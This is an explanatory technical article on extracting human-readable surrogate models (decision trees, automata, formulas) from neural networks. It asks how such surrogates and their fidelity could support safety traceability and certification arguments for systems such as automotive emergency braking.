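# Human-readable surrogate models of neural networks as evidence for safety traceability and certification

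## Why do safety traces break off at a neural network?

A human-readable surrogate model is a simple model, such as a small decision tree or a list of if-then rules, that engineers build to imitate a more complicated one, in this case a deep neural network. The network uses numerical weights to turn an input such as a camera image into an output such as "pedestrian ahead". A training procedure sets those weights from examples, and nobody can read them like ordinary source code. This is a problem in cars, aircraft and other products where a software failure can kill, because safety assessors expect to trace every safety requirement to the piece of software that meets it. One proposal is to let assessors trace requirements to a surrogate.

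Certification is the step at which an authority or an independent assessor accepts that a product meets a safety standard. Two standards recur in this literature: ISO 26262, for the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles, and DO-178C, for software on board aircraft. The developer has to persuade the authority or assessor, and in the car industry does so with a safety case. Markus Borg, a software engineering researcher at the Swedish institute RISE, defined a safety case as a structured argument for why a system is adequately safe in a specific context. His definition appears in his contribution to Greenyer, Lochau and Vogel (2019), *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)*, the report of a research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl.

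The argument follows a chain of documents. Sahar Kokaly summarises the ISO 26262 version in a short paper in *Grand Challenges of Traceability* (Antoniol, Cleland-Huang and colleagues, 2017), a volume of workshop abstracts. Engineers identify hazards and their risks, then derive safety goals. They refine the goals into functional safety requirements, then into technical requirements that refer to particular components, and finally into separate requirements for software and hardware. The chain ends with the evidence, which includes test results, analyses and sometimes expert opinion.

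### What trace links are for

A trace link is a recorded connection between two of these items, which engineers call artefacts. It can be as simple as a comment in the source code. In an example from *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018), an engineer links requirement REQ_123 to the function f_1456 by typing the requirement's number in a comment just above the function.

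Most requirements, such as "The software shall warn the driver when the car exceeds the speed limit", are too broad to trace to a single function. Engineers therefore distinguish high-level requirements, which state what the software must do, from low-level requirements, from which a programmer can write the code "without further information", in the words of DO-178C. A low-level requirement for the speed warning might read "Every 100 milliseconds, compare the measured speed with the stored limit, and set the warning flag if the speed exceeds the limit by more than 3 km/h." Engineers develop low-level requirements alongside the software architecture, because they can assign detailed requirements to functions only after they have split the task into those functions. Together, the low-level requirements and the architecture should be enough to write the program.

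Aravantinos and Diehl describe a trace, which proves nothing by itself, as a pragmatic substitute for a proper argument. Its main merit is that it makes engineers think about why a piece of code is there. If a requirement has no code traced to it, the developers have probably forgotten to implement it. A function that traces to no requirement may be superfluous, or it may add behaviour that nobody wanted. Assessors also use these links to find where development went wrong.

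The effort of tracing has some experimental support. Patrick Mäder, in the same volume as Kokaly, reports a controlled experiment in which 71 people carried out programming tasks on two existing projects, half of the tasks with trace links and half without. With the links, they worked 24% faster on average and produced 50% more correct solutions. The participants were changing code rather than assessing its safety, so the result bears on certification only indirectly. In his Dagstuhl statement, Borg calls complete traceability from safety requirements to implementation and test cases the "backbone evidence" of the safety case. He then asks what happens when one of those links ends in a deep neural network.

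### What goes wrong at the network

Borg had raised the question two years earlier with Cristofer Englund and Boris Durán, in a two-page abstract in the *Grand Challenges* volume. Their example is a self-driving car that must stop for crossing pedestrians and uses an image-recognition network to detect them. An engineer can still type the requirement's number above the line of code that calls the network, which makes the trace formally complete. But an assessor who follows the trace finds the decision to stop spread across what may be hundreds of millions of weights. Borg, Englund and Durán point out that nobody can code-review such a component or test it exhaustively, and they ask how a developer could then justify calling the car reasonably safe.

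Once tracing reaches a neural network, it can reveal neither unmet requirements nor unjustified behaviour. Suppose the requirements mention wheelchair users and the developers overlooked them. In hand-written software, the requirement would have no function linked to it, and somebody would notice. With a network, the requirement links to the same file as every other requirement about pedestrians, whether or not the network ever learned to recognise a wheelchair. Or suppose the network has come to rely on zebra crossings and tends to miss people who cross elsewhere. In source code, this might show up as a condition that no requirement justifies. In the network, this behaviour has no location of its own, and the weights that produce it also serve useful functions.

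The usual testing methods do not fill this gap either. ISO 26262 calls for inspections of the source code and measurements of how much of the code the tests exercise. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund et al., 2018), a literature review combined with workshops in the Swedish automotive industry, concludes that these techniques do not apply to deep networks. Workshop participants were unsure what complete coverage would mean for such a network. A network's hand-written code is short and performs much the same arithmetic on every image, so a handful of images can exercise nearly all of it while revealing almost nothing about what the weights encode.

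Aravantinos and Diehl argue that the chain already breaks one level above its illegible bottom, between high-level and low-level requirements. If engineers could divide "recognise pedestrians" into subproblems precise enough to count as low-level requirements, they could also program the solutions by hand. They use networks for tasks where such attempts have failed. In computer vision, the standard example, networks outperformed decades of human engineering by finding better decompositions of their own. On this view, the low-level requirements are missing more because of the tasks people give to networks than because of networks themselves.

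The argument seems right for perception, but it does not hold everywhere, and Aravantinos and Diehl say only that it holds "generally". A developer may also use a network to store a large precomputed table in less memory, or to speed up a calculation that engineers already understand, and in those cases a readable specification already exists. In workshops that Borg, Englund and colleagues ran, defining verifiable low-level requirements appeared to be one of the greatest challenges, which supports the argument for perception.

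The later paper *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) gives an idea of how far refinement can get. It presents a complete safety case for the machine-learning component of SMIRK, an emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator. The paper starts with a single requirement, to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent, and derives twelve requirements for the component. For example, the component must identify pedestrians within 80 metres with an accuracy of 93% and miss no more than 7% of them within 50 metres. These requirements are exact and testable, but none of them would help a programmer write a pedestrian detector, so in the sense of DO-178C they are still high-level requirements.

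The diagnosis has changed little since. According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), a network has no low-level design that links requirements to source code, because the training process and the weights replace the code and the requirements document specifies neither. The paper also cites non-deterministic behaviour, which seems a weaker reason because a typical image classifier with fixed weights always gives the same answer for the same image, and a reviewer still cannot read the classifier.

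If Aravantinos and Diehl are right, a surrogate would give a readable account of what the network does but would not supply the missing low-level requirements. The reviewer would have to compare that account directly with a broad requirement such as "stop for crossing pedestrians" and judge for herself whether each rule serves it.

### Where a trace could end instead

Borg, Englund and Durán wanted to help the industry determine where traces from safety requirements should end to make certification possible. In one sentence on future work, they named three candidates: a safety cage around the network, a human-interpretable model of the network, and the examples used to train and test it.

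A safety cage is a supervisor that monitors the network's input. In the design that Borg, Englund and colleagues discussed with industry, it raises an alert when an input looks unlike the training data and hands control to a "safe track" that contains no machine learning. A reviewer whose trace ends there could inspect and test this fallback by traditional methods and would learn what the car does when the input is unfamiliar, but she would not learn how the network recognises pedestrians in normal operation.

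If the reviewer looked at the training examples, she would find perhaps a million pictures of pedestrians crossing in various kinds of traffic. She could check whether the pictures include children or people in dark clothing, but she would still have to guess what the network learned from them.

A human-interpretable model would be much closer to source code, with rules or branches that she can read one by one and compare with the requirement. One branch might lead to braking whenever an upright figure is within a certain distance and moving towards the lane. But this model does not run in the car, so the trace needs one more link, from the readable model to the network. To establish that link, somebody has to show that the two behave alike; an engineer typing a comment is not enough. Borg, Englund and Durán did not say how to build such a model or how to show this.

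Two years later, at Dagstuhl, Borg listed different places where a trace might end: the source code that calls a machine-learning library, the model, its architecture, its weights, and specific training examples. He suspected that a safety case might need several of them, since safety evidence is usually meant to be exhaustive. His statement was titled "Explainability First!", but the list did not include a separate readable model.

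SMIRK followed the other two routes as well. A matrix links its twelve requirements to requirements on the data, such as that the images must show pedestrians at all distances from 10 to 100 metres. Two of the twelve, including one about processing speed, have no matching data requirement. SMIRK also has a safety cage, which includes a rule engine with common-sense checks, such as that pedestrians do not fly, and an anomaly detector. The detector is an autoencoder, so a trace that ends in the cage still ends partly in a neural network, which it was supposed to avoid. The published list of SMIRK's components contains no readable model of the pedestrian detector. This is weak evidence against using such a model, because the project did not report trying one and abandoning it, and its simulated world was a clear-weather country road with at most one pedestrian.

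Aravantinos and Diehl considered explainable AI, the research field that tries to make the decisions of such models understandable, but set it aside as not mature enough. They also rejected tracing each weight to the training examples that influenced it most. Software could produce those links automatically, but nobody could interpret the role of a single neuron, so a reviewer would understand neither the weights nor their connection to anything else. They proposed replacing the low-level requirements and the software architecture with the training data, the network's architecture and the "learning configuration" (everything else that determines the result of training, including the random seeds). Where an artefact is unintelligible, they proposed that the traces record the engineers' decisions instead.

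The second substitution traces each new version of the network to its predecessor and to the predecessor's score. Engineers develop networks by trial and error, so they can usually justify a version only by showing that it beats the previous one. To do this, they must define a metric that suits the task. For example, mistaking a car for a pedestrian might be acceptable, but not the reverse. A reviewer can then follow the traces to check whether each step was an improvement. If the metric changes during the project, the engineers have to re-examine the whole sequence.

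Aravantinos and Diehl concede that a developer could cheat by presenting the final version as a lucky first attempt. They consider making everyone start from a catalogue of approved simple networks and add one layer at a time, but note that some designs improve results only once several layers are in place. The safety conference SAFECOMP 2019 rejected their paper, and they appended the reviews to it. One reviewer praised the history of versions and scores as an excellent combination of design and testing traceability, while another objected that it lacked a concrete metric. More fundamentally, an assessor can learn from such a history why version 40 replaced version 39, but not how the network reaches its decision. She can infer whether version 40 stops for a wheelchair user only if the metric happens to count wheelchair users.

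### What "surrogate" means here, and in aviation

The human-interpretable model that Borg, Englund and Durán had in mind is what machine-learning researchers call a surrogate. The network, f, is the trained deep neural network that runs in the product. The surrogate, g, is a model built to imitate f that a person can inspect. The builder typically feeds inputs to f, records its outputs, and fits g to them. A good surrogate reproduces f's errors as well as its correct answers. If f overlooks pedestrians at dusk, g should overlook them too, because a surrogate that corrected the error would mislead the assessor. The measure of success is fidelity, which is how often, or how closely, g matches f on a stated set of inputs.

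A global surrogate imitates the network over its whole input range, while a local one imitates it only near a given input, such as an image on which the car failed to brake, and may help to investigate that failure. But a requirement to stop for crossing pedestrians applies to every crossing, so a trace for it would need a global surrogate, or a great many local ones and an argument that together they cover enough cases.

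In aviation, "surrogate" often has the reverse meaning. The machine-learning guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines a surrogate model generally as a mathematical model that approximates the behaviour of a complex system, and gives aircraft performance, propulsion and flight dynamics as examples. Engineers use such models when physical prototypes would be impractical or too expensive. A neural network can itself be the surrogate, approximating a physical system or a slow simulation of one. Car engineers use the word this way too. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues cite earlier work that used surrogate models to find critical test scenarios for a pedestrian detection system with few simulations. "Validation of the surrogate" in a certification document may therefore well refer to the neural network rather than a readable model of it, so readers should check which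 is meant.

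## How is a readable model extracted from a network?

An engineer usually extracts a surrogate in five steps. She chooses a set of inputs, runs the network on them, fits a readable model to the network's outputs, prunes that model until a person can follow it, and measures how often its outputs match the network's on inputs she did not use for fitting.

A hypothetical braking network has two inputs, the closing speed v between a car and an obstacle (0 to 40 metres per second) and the gap d between them (0 to 100 metres). The network brakes when d is less than v²/16, the distance the car needs to stop if it slows by 8 m/s every second. The engineer does not know this formula. She has only the trained network, which she can run on any speed and gap in these ranges.

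She picks 10,000 pairs of speed and gap, spread evenly over both ranges, and records whether the network brakes. To these records she fits a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in an answer (a leaf). If she allows four equal speed intervals with one gap threshold in each, the best fit comes out close to this:

- below 10 m/s, brake if the gap is under 1.6 m
- from 10 to 20 m/s, brake if it is under 14.1 m
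- from 20 to 30 m/s, brake if it is under 39.1 m
- above 30 m/s, brake if it is under 76.6 m

A reviewer can read these rules at a glance, but they disagree with the network on 6.25% of evenly spread inputs. For example, at 39 m/s with a gap of 90 m, the network brakes and the tree does not. A tree grown without a size limit would have hundreds of leaves and match the network more closely. Pruning would then merge the leaves that contribute least to the agreement.

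The network, rather than a person, labels the surrogate's training examples, so an engineer can label as many inputs as she wants by running the network on them. Finding realistic inputs is harder, especially for image networks. Any speed and gap within range describe a possible traffic situation, but random pixels almost never form a street scene. A reviewer also couldn't interpret a threshold on a single pixel, so surrogates for image networks tend to use concepts or internal features.

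For the last step, the engineer can compute fidelity for the whole tree or for each leaf. *ReasonX* (2026), a tool for reasoning about decision trees, computes it for each leaf, as the estimated probability that the black box gives the same prediction as the leaf. A reviewer who compares rules with requirements one at a time needs leaf-level fidelity, because an average can hide a weak rule. The braking tree's predictions differ from the network's on 1.6% of inputs below 10 m/s, but on 10.9% above 30 m/s, where crashes are worst. Fidelity also differs from accuracy. In *Faithful to What?* (2025), a linear surrogate closely matched a network that predicts medical insurance costs, yet underperformed on the actual costs.

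### Where to spend the queries

Researchers were extracting rules from neural networks by the late 1980s, but many early methods required a particular architecture or training procedure. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) presented TREPAN, an algorithm that requires only the ability to run the network. In ordinary tree learning, every split divides the examples, so tests near the bottom of the tree are chosen using very few of them. TREPAN addresses this by generating new inputs that satisfy all the tests on the path from the root. In the experiments, whenever fewer than 1,000 examples were available for choosing a split, it generated enough to reach that number.

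TREPAN grows the tree by expanding the node with the largest expected gain in fidelity. It scores each node n as reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)), where reach is the share of inputs that arrive at the node. A node with 20% reach and 90% fidelity scores 0.02, so TREPAN expands it before a node with 2% reach and 50% fidelity, which scores 0.01. This makes good use of a small tree, but it is a drawback for safety because the tree may reach its size limit before TREPAN expands the node that covers a rare, dangerous situation.

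A test in a TREPAN tree can require that at least m of n conditions hold, so one test can replace several ordinary splits. TREPAN makes a node a leaf once it can establish with about 95% confidence that at least 95% of the inputs reaching that node belong to one class. It also stops growing the tree at a size limit, which Craven and Shavlik set at 15 internal nodes.

The TREPAN algorithm was tested on four classification tasks, with networks that had at most 40 units in a single hidden layer. Fidelity, the share of cases in which the extracted tree agreed with its network, ranged from 85.7% for recognising promoters in DNA to 95.9% for predicting the party of members of Congress from their votes. The extracted trees were more accurate than trees that C4.5, a standard algorithm, learned directly from the data. On heart disease, the network was right in 84.5% of cases, the TREPAN tree in 81.8%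 and the C4.5 tree in 71.0%. On protein-coding DNA, the TREPAN tree had 10 internal nodes and the C4.5 tree had 155. These results are respectable for 1996, but even the most faithful tree disagreed with its network on about one case in 24.

TREPAN generates inputs by drawing each feature separately from that feature's distribution in the training data, so it can query the network on unrealistic inputs, such as a five-year-old who weighs 90 kilos. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) instead fits a mixture of Gaussian clusters to the training inputs, which preserves some of the relations between features. The tests along a path through the extracted tree confine inputs to a box, and the algorithm samples directly from the part of each cluster inside that box. An older method, born-again trees, sampled from the whole distribution and discarded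 the points that fell outside the box, which left very few points at the deeper nodes.

To choose a split, Bastani and colleagues measure how mixed the network's answers are in a region C:

H = (1 − Σ p_y²) × Pr[C]

Here p_y is the share of the region's inputs that the network assigns to class y, and Pr[C] is the probability that an input falls in the region. H is zero if the network assigns all of the region's inputs to the same class. The algorithm picks the feature and threshold that reduce H the most.

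With enough samples per node, the extracted tree provably comes arbitrarily close to the tree that the same procedure would build from unlimited samples. But this result does not limit how much either tree can differ from the network. An eight-leaf tree for the braking network will disagree with that network on several per cent of inputs, however many samples the engineer uses.

In their experiments, active sampling beat CART, another standard tree learner, on every dataset, though often by little. The fidelity score (maximum 1) was 0.997 against 0.964 for a network that classifies skin diseases, and 0.842 against 0.820 for one on prostate cancer. They also extracted ten trees from the same diabetes model, which was a random forest rather than a network, and compared them in pairs. With 2,000 samples per node, 52% of corresponding nodes contained the same test, and with 20,000 samples 67%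 did. For born-again trees, the figures were 22% and 25%. Even with 20,000 samples, about a third of the nodes differed between extractions, which complicates linking a requirement to a particular branch.

All these algorithms are greedy, meaning they choose one split at a time and never revise it. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, class greedy tree-building as a heuristic and review solvers that search for provably optimal trees, with scale as the main obstacle. According to *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024), learning decision trees from queries alone is theoretically hard, but an algorithm that also uses the network's internal representation can do it in polynomial time, so the work grows manageably with the size of the problem. The polynomial-time result assumes that this representation encodes the tree's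 intermediate steps in a simple, linear way.

### Soft trees

An ordinary tree compares one feature with a threshold at each node. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, let every node weigh all the inputs at once. An input x takes the right-hand branch at node i with probability

p_i(x) = σ(β(x·w_i + b_i))

where w_i is a list of learned weights, b_i is a learned offset, σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and β controls how sharp the decision is. Each leaf holds a fixed probability for every class, and the tree's output is the distribution at the leaf that x is most likely to reach. Since nothing in this construction jumps, the engineer can fix the tree's size in advance and adjust all its parameters together by gradient descent, the method that also trains networks. A penalty discourages nodes from sending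 nearly every input the same way.

The training targets are soft too, mixing the correct label with the network's own probabilities. For a handwritten 3, the network might give 80% for a 3 and 15% for an 8. These probabilities contain information about how digits resemble each other, which the label alone lacks. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, a soft tree with eight levels reached 94.45% accuracy when trained on the correct labels and 96.76% when trained on the mixed targets. The network reached 99.21%.

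Frosst and Hinton wanted a readable classifier to use in place of the network, and they reported its accuracy but not its fidelity to the network. Their accuracy figures imply that the tree and the network agreed on between 95.97% and 97.55% of the test digits, where the lower bound is the smallest share that both could have classified correctly. Training on targets that include the correct labels makes the tree less likely to reproduce the network's mistakes, so an engineer who wants a surrogate for safety review would do better to train on the network's outputs alone.

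It is debatable how readable such a tree is. To follow one decision, a reviewer has to interpret eight filters, each the size of the image. Some filters make sense. For example, one node that separates 3s from 8s responds to ink in the two places where extra strokes would turn a 3 into an 8. In a more recent variant, *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) trains a soft tree to make bridge maintenance decisions, converts it into a hard oblique tree, whose tests are yes-or-no questions about weighted sums of inputs, and then prunes it.

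### Searching for disagreements

Trees suit inputs of a fixed size. For a network that reads sequences of any length, such as text or a stream of commands, a finite automaton fits better. It has a finite number of states, moves between them as it reads each symbol, and accepts or rejects the sequence depending on the state it ends in. Dana Angluin's algorithm L\* (1987) learns such an automaton by asking a "teacher" two kinds of question. A membership query asks whether a given sequence belongs to the target language. An equivalence query asks whether a proposed automaton is correct and requests a counterexample if it is not. *A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean* (2026) provides a machine-checked proof of the algorithm. The correctness of L\* depends on the teacher answering both kinds of question correctly, but a network can only answer membership queries, by classifying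 the sequence.

In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) replace the equivalence query with a comparison between two automata. A recurrent network updates a list of numbers, its state, after each symbol. They divide the space of possible states into regions and treat each region as one state of a rough automaton, which they compare with L\*'s automaton. When the two classify a sequence differently, they run the network on that sequence to see which is wrong. If L\*'s automaton is wrong, the sequence is a counterexample, and L\* uses it to revise its automaton. If the rough automaton is wrong, they split one of its regions and compare again. The process ends when the two automata agree, but this does not guarantee that either matches the network.

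A deliberate search finds inputs that random testing misses. For two networks trained to recognise balanced parentheses, the automata that Weiss and colleagues extracted agreed with the networks on 99.98% of the training sequences and handled brackets nested eight deep. When random sampling replaced the search, agreement fell to 87% and 94%, and the automata handled a depth of only two or three. Another network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, made no errors on 40,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples, but the search found within seconds that it wrongly accepted "25.net". The extraction did not produce a usable automaton for a reviewer to read, however. It reached one with 134 states that was almost random on the training set, then ran out of time.

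The successors of this method no longer need access to the network's state. da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, extract grammars that allow nesting from any model that gives yes-or-no answers, including transformers, the architecture behind current language models. They replace the equivalence query with random sampling and accept a proposal if it agrees with the network on

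n(i) = (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2)

samples at the i-th attempt. With probability at least 1 − δ, the accepted surrogate then disagrees on no more than a share ε of the distribution that produced the samples. With both parameters at 0.005, this takes about 1,200 samples at the first attempt and some 140 more at each later one.

An experiment by da Silva and Yovine shows how much the extracted model depends on the choice of inputs. They extracted a grammar from a transformer trained on balanced brackets, using an existing method that counts every ill-formed string as rejected without running the network on it. The method produced the correct two-rule bracket grammar. When they ran the network on 12,001 ill-formed strings, it accepted 9,535 of them. A reviewer who saw only the grammar would have concluded that the network had learned the task perfectly.

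*Teaching a Tree to Recover* (2026) applies the same principle to trees. Its "teacher" is a language model that supervises another system. The tree starts with short, general rules and adds a test to a rule only when the language model is observed to contradict it.

### Surrogates for a single input

A local surrogate avoids most of these difficulties by covering much less ground. The best-known method is LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. To explain the network's output for an input x, it looks for the model g, within a family G of readable models, that minimises

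L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g)

The loss L measures how badly g imitates the network f near x, and Ω measures the complexity of g, for instance the depth of a tree or the number of non-zero weights in a linear formula. The function π_x defines "near". LIME generates variations of x, runs the network on each, and gives each variation z the weight π_x(z) = exp(−D(x,z)²/σ²), where D is the distance from x and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. L is the weighted sum of the squared differences between the outputs of f and g. In their experiments, Ribeiro and colleagues used linear models and replaced the complexity penalty with a hard limit on the number of features. For images, the features are patches of similar pixels, which LIME switches on and off.

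Near a speed of 20 m/s and a gap of 25 m, the boundary of the braking network is almost the straight line d = 2.5v − 25. An engineer investigating an incident at that speed learns from this line that each extra metre per second adds about 2.5 metres to the gap at which the network starts to brake. At 40 m/s, however, the line gives a gap of 75 m, but the network starts to brake at 100 m.

A linear surrogate may fit a network badly even near the input it is meant to explain. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) trained networks of increasing depth on five datasets and measured how closely different local surrogates matched them. As layers were added, linear models lost fidelity fastest and soft trees lost the least. Ordinary trees no longer matched the networks well at two or three hidden layers.

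### The language of the surrogate

In the braking example, the engineer can calculate exactly how fidelity improves as the tree grows. Suppose the tree has n equal speed intervals with one gap threshold in each. The threshold is level while the network's boundary rises, so the two disagree in a sliver on either side of the point where they cross. The combined area of the slivers in one interval is a quarter of the interval's width times the boundary's rise across it. Each width is 40/n and the rises add up to 100, so the total area of disagreement is ¼ × (40/n) × 100 = 1,000/n. The whole input range has an area of 4,000, so the tree and the network disagree on 1/(4n) of evenly spread inputs.

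The engineer has to double the size of the tree to halve the disagreement. Using narrower intervals at high speeds, where the boundary is steeper, would reduce the disagreement by only about a ninth. Replacing the level threshold in each interval with a sloping line reduces it to about 1/(16n²), where n is the number of intervals, so a far smaller tree is enough.

| Surrogate of the braking network | Size | Disagreement |
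|---|---|---|
| Level thresholds, 4 intervals | 8 leaves | 6.25% |
| Level thresholds, 32 intervals | 64 leaves | 0.78% |
| Level thresholds, 25,000 intervals | 50,000 leaves | 0.001% |
| Sloping lines, 80 intervals | 160 leaves | 0.001% |
| Formula: brake if d < v²/16 | 1 line | none |

Size, readability and fidelity therefore trade off, but how they do so depends on the language in which the engineer writes the surrogate. The 50,000-leaf tree is no more faithful than the 160-leaf one and far less readable, and the formula is better than both. The network is equally simple in all five rows, but someone who saw only the large tree might well conclude that it was complicated.

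Engineers can also give the tree better features. With v² − 16d as an input, a single test reproduces the braking network. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) reports a similar improvement for trees extracted from networks that steer cooperating drones. Trees that used the 14 raw measurements reached 78.2% fidelity, while trees that used 50 features designed for the task, such as the distance to the nearest target, reached 97.9%. The more faithful trees still have about 1,800 leaves per drone at a depth of 15 and 4,200 at a depth of 20. A reviewer who spent one minute on each leaf would need 30 hours for the smaller tree.

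A larger surrogate can be less faithful to the network than a smaller one. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) imitated a network that reconfigures a power grid. A tree with 100 leaves picked the network's preferred action in 78.3% of test states, while a forest of 100 trees with 190,628 nodes did so in only 63.3%. They suspect this happened because the labels were drawn at random from the network's probabilities instead of always being its preferred action.

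Not all developers aim for the highest fidelity. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) limits a tree for a balancing task to seven levels to keep it readable, and judges it mainly by whether it can keep its balance for 1,000 steps in each of 50 trials. This test suits a tree that will itself be the controller, as with VIPER, an algorithm that extracts trees from control networks. Passing it is weaker evidence about the network, because two controllers can both keep their balance while choosing different actions.

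Symbolic regression is the usual tool for extracting formulas. *SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) applies symbolic regression software to networks. The software keeps populations of candidate formulas, changes and recombines them at random, and favours those that are accurate and short. It counts the symbols in each formula (v × v ÷ 16 has five) and returns the most accurate formula found at each length. By default, it then recommends the one at which the error falls most steeply per added symbol. The braking network outputs only yes or no, so the engineer would first find the gap at which the output switches at each of, say, fifty speeds, and then fit a formula to those fifty points.

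The best complexity for a formula also depends on how its error is measured. In *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026), a formula of complexity 30 best fitted the system's instantaneous rates of change, but one of complexity 23 was more accurate over a full simulated trajectory.

The number of possible formulas grows rapidly with the number of inputs. *From GNNs to Symbolic Surrogates via Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Delay Prediction* (2025) addresses this by replacing the network one block at a time, with formulas of at most 35 symbols per block. *Teaching the Teacher* (2025) instead changes the network, controlling how smooth its function is before fitting a formula to it. This method is available only to developers who can still retrain the network.

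A formula can also be unreadable. Tan and colleagues fitted one to a small language model's conversions from Celsius to Fahrenheit. The correct rule, 9/5 x + 32, was among the candidates, but the recommended formula was a sum of fractions with constants such as 168.86 and 129.65. This formula presumably fits the model's errors better than the correct rule does, but a reviewer could do very little with it.

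Programs are the most flexible language so far. *Interpreting Neural Combinatorial Optimization via Evolving Programmatic Bottlenecks* (Duan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a collection of short programs to imitate networks that plan delivery routes. Each program scores the possible next stops. A language model writes the programs and revises them using the cases where they differ most from the network. When progress stalls, the method adds programs for situations that no existing program handles and prunes redundant ones. A reviewer can read every program and see how much weight each one had in a decision, but a small neural network sets those weights.

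## What must be shown before a trace that ends in the surrogate says anything about the network?

Suppose the braking network from the last section is required to brake whenever the car is travelling above 39 m/s (about 140 km/h) and the gap is under 90 m. An engineer extracts the tree with 32 speed intervals and links the requirement to its top branch, which covers speeds from 38.75 to 40 m/s and brakes if the gap is under 96.9 m. A reviewer who follows the link sees that 96.9 is more than 90 and is satisfied, but she has checked only the tree, not the network that runs in the car.

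Written out in full, the argument has five steps:

1. The requirement: above 39 m/s, brake whenever the gap is under 90 m.
2. The element of the surrogate to which the requirement traces: the top branch.
3. The surrogate claim: the top branch meets the requirement.
4. The agreement claim: the network does what the tree does.
5. The conclusion: the network meets the requirement.

The reviewer can settle step 3 by reading one line. Step 4 is the only premise about the network, and if it is false, her review of the surrogate does not apply to the network.

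### The argument as a safety case

Safety engineers often draw such arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). A GSN diagram, as Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, explain, starts from a top goal, which is a claim. Strategies break it down into sub-goals until there is evidence, called a solution, under each one. For the braking network, the diagram would look roughly like this:

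- Goal 1: The network brakes whenever the speed is above 39 m/s and the gap is under 90 m. (Context: speeds up to 40 m/s, gaps up to 100 m.)
  - Strategy: Argue from the extracted tree.
    - Goal 2: The tree's top branch meets the requirement. (Solution: the record of the reviewer's inspection.)
    - Goal 3: The network agrees with the tree wherever the requirement applies. (Solution: test results or a proof.)

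The argument depends mainly on Goal 3. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for frontier AI, points out that a solution in GSN is only a reference to data or results. A report that the tree matched the network on 99.2% of evenly spread inputs could be a solution, but it would not support Goal 3 as worded, because Goal 3 concerns particular inputs and allows no exceptions. The engineer has to find stronger evidence or weaken Goal 3, which also weakens Goal 1. GSN also has a marker, the assurance claim point, for claims that come with a statement of confidence, and Goal 3 is where this diagram most needs one.

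*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) summarises two conditions that UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, sets for a valid argument. Evidence must support every claim, and the evidence must rest on factual, objective data. An engineer who offers the tree as evidence for Goal 3 fails the first condition, because it is still in question whether the tree resembles the network.

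Even a well-supported Goal 1 is a modest claim. Zhao and colleagues warn that evidence for low-level claims, such as a proof that small changes to one input do not change the network's answer, is not enough on its own to justify claims about the safety of the whole system. Evidence from a surrogate is also low-level. It does not show that 90 m is the right distance, or that the sensor measures the gap correctly.

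Zhao and colleagues propose a framework based on the probability that the network fails on a random input, with each input weighted by how often it occurs in operation. In one example, formal verification has covered all but a share ε of the input space. They conclude that the failure probability is at most ε, but only with some confidence θ, because the verification tool may have bugs and neighbouring inputs may not share the same correct answer. Assessors then raise their confidence as the system operates without failure. A claim that the surrogate agrees with the network needs the same treatment, and evidence from a surrogate could presumably contribute to the initial confidence.

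A safety case can also include a claim about readability itself. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) describes a GSN pattern by Ward and Habli for arguing that a machine-learning system is interpretable. The first step is to ask why the project needs interpretability. A clear 64-leaf tree might do much to support such a claim without providing any support for Goal 3.

### Exact agreement

The simplest way to complete the argument is to show that the network f and the surrogate g give the same outputs. If g meets the requirement everywhere in a region of inputs, and f(x) = g(x) for every x in that region, then f meets it there too.

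The tree and the braking network disagree on some inputs, but they only need to agree where this requirement applies, at speeds above 39 m/s and gaps under 90 m. Both always brake there. In the top branch, they disagree only at gaps between about 93.8 and 100 m.

However, since the tree always brakes in that region, proving that the network agrees with it there means proving that the network always brakes there, which is the requirement itself. The engineer could have proved that without the tree. The tree is useful if she establishes agreement once, for a large part of the input range, and then uses it for many requirements, including some not yet written. *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (Qin, Hashemi and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar benefit when engineers modify a simulation model. Instead of repeating every analysis, they can show that the new model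 stays close to the old one and carry the old results over.

Exact agreement is hard to establish even for tiny networks. In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) trained networks to do arithmetic and run arbitrary programs by reading and writing symbols on a grid. One of these networks has only 4,335 parameters. The addition networks saw numbers of at most three digits in training, yet made every move correctly in tests with 5,000 digits. Papazov and colleagues extracted finite-state controllers from the trained networks and proved that these controllers were equivalent to the intended algorithms. To extend the proofs to the networks themselves, they needed further assumptions about the networks' stability, which they supported with experiments. In the terms of the braking example, they proved the surrogate claim, but the agreement claim still depends partly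 on testing.

### Agreement within a margin

If the outputs are numbers, near-equality can be enough. If f(x) and g(x) never differ by more than ε in a region, and g meets the requirement there with at least ε to spare, then f meets it as well.

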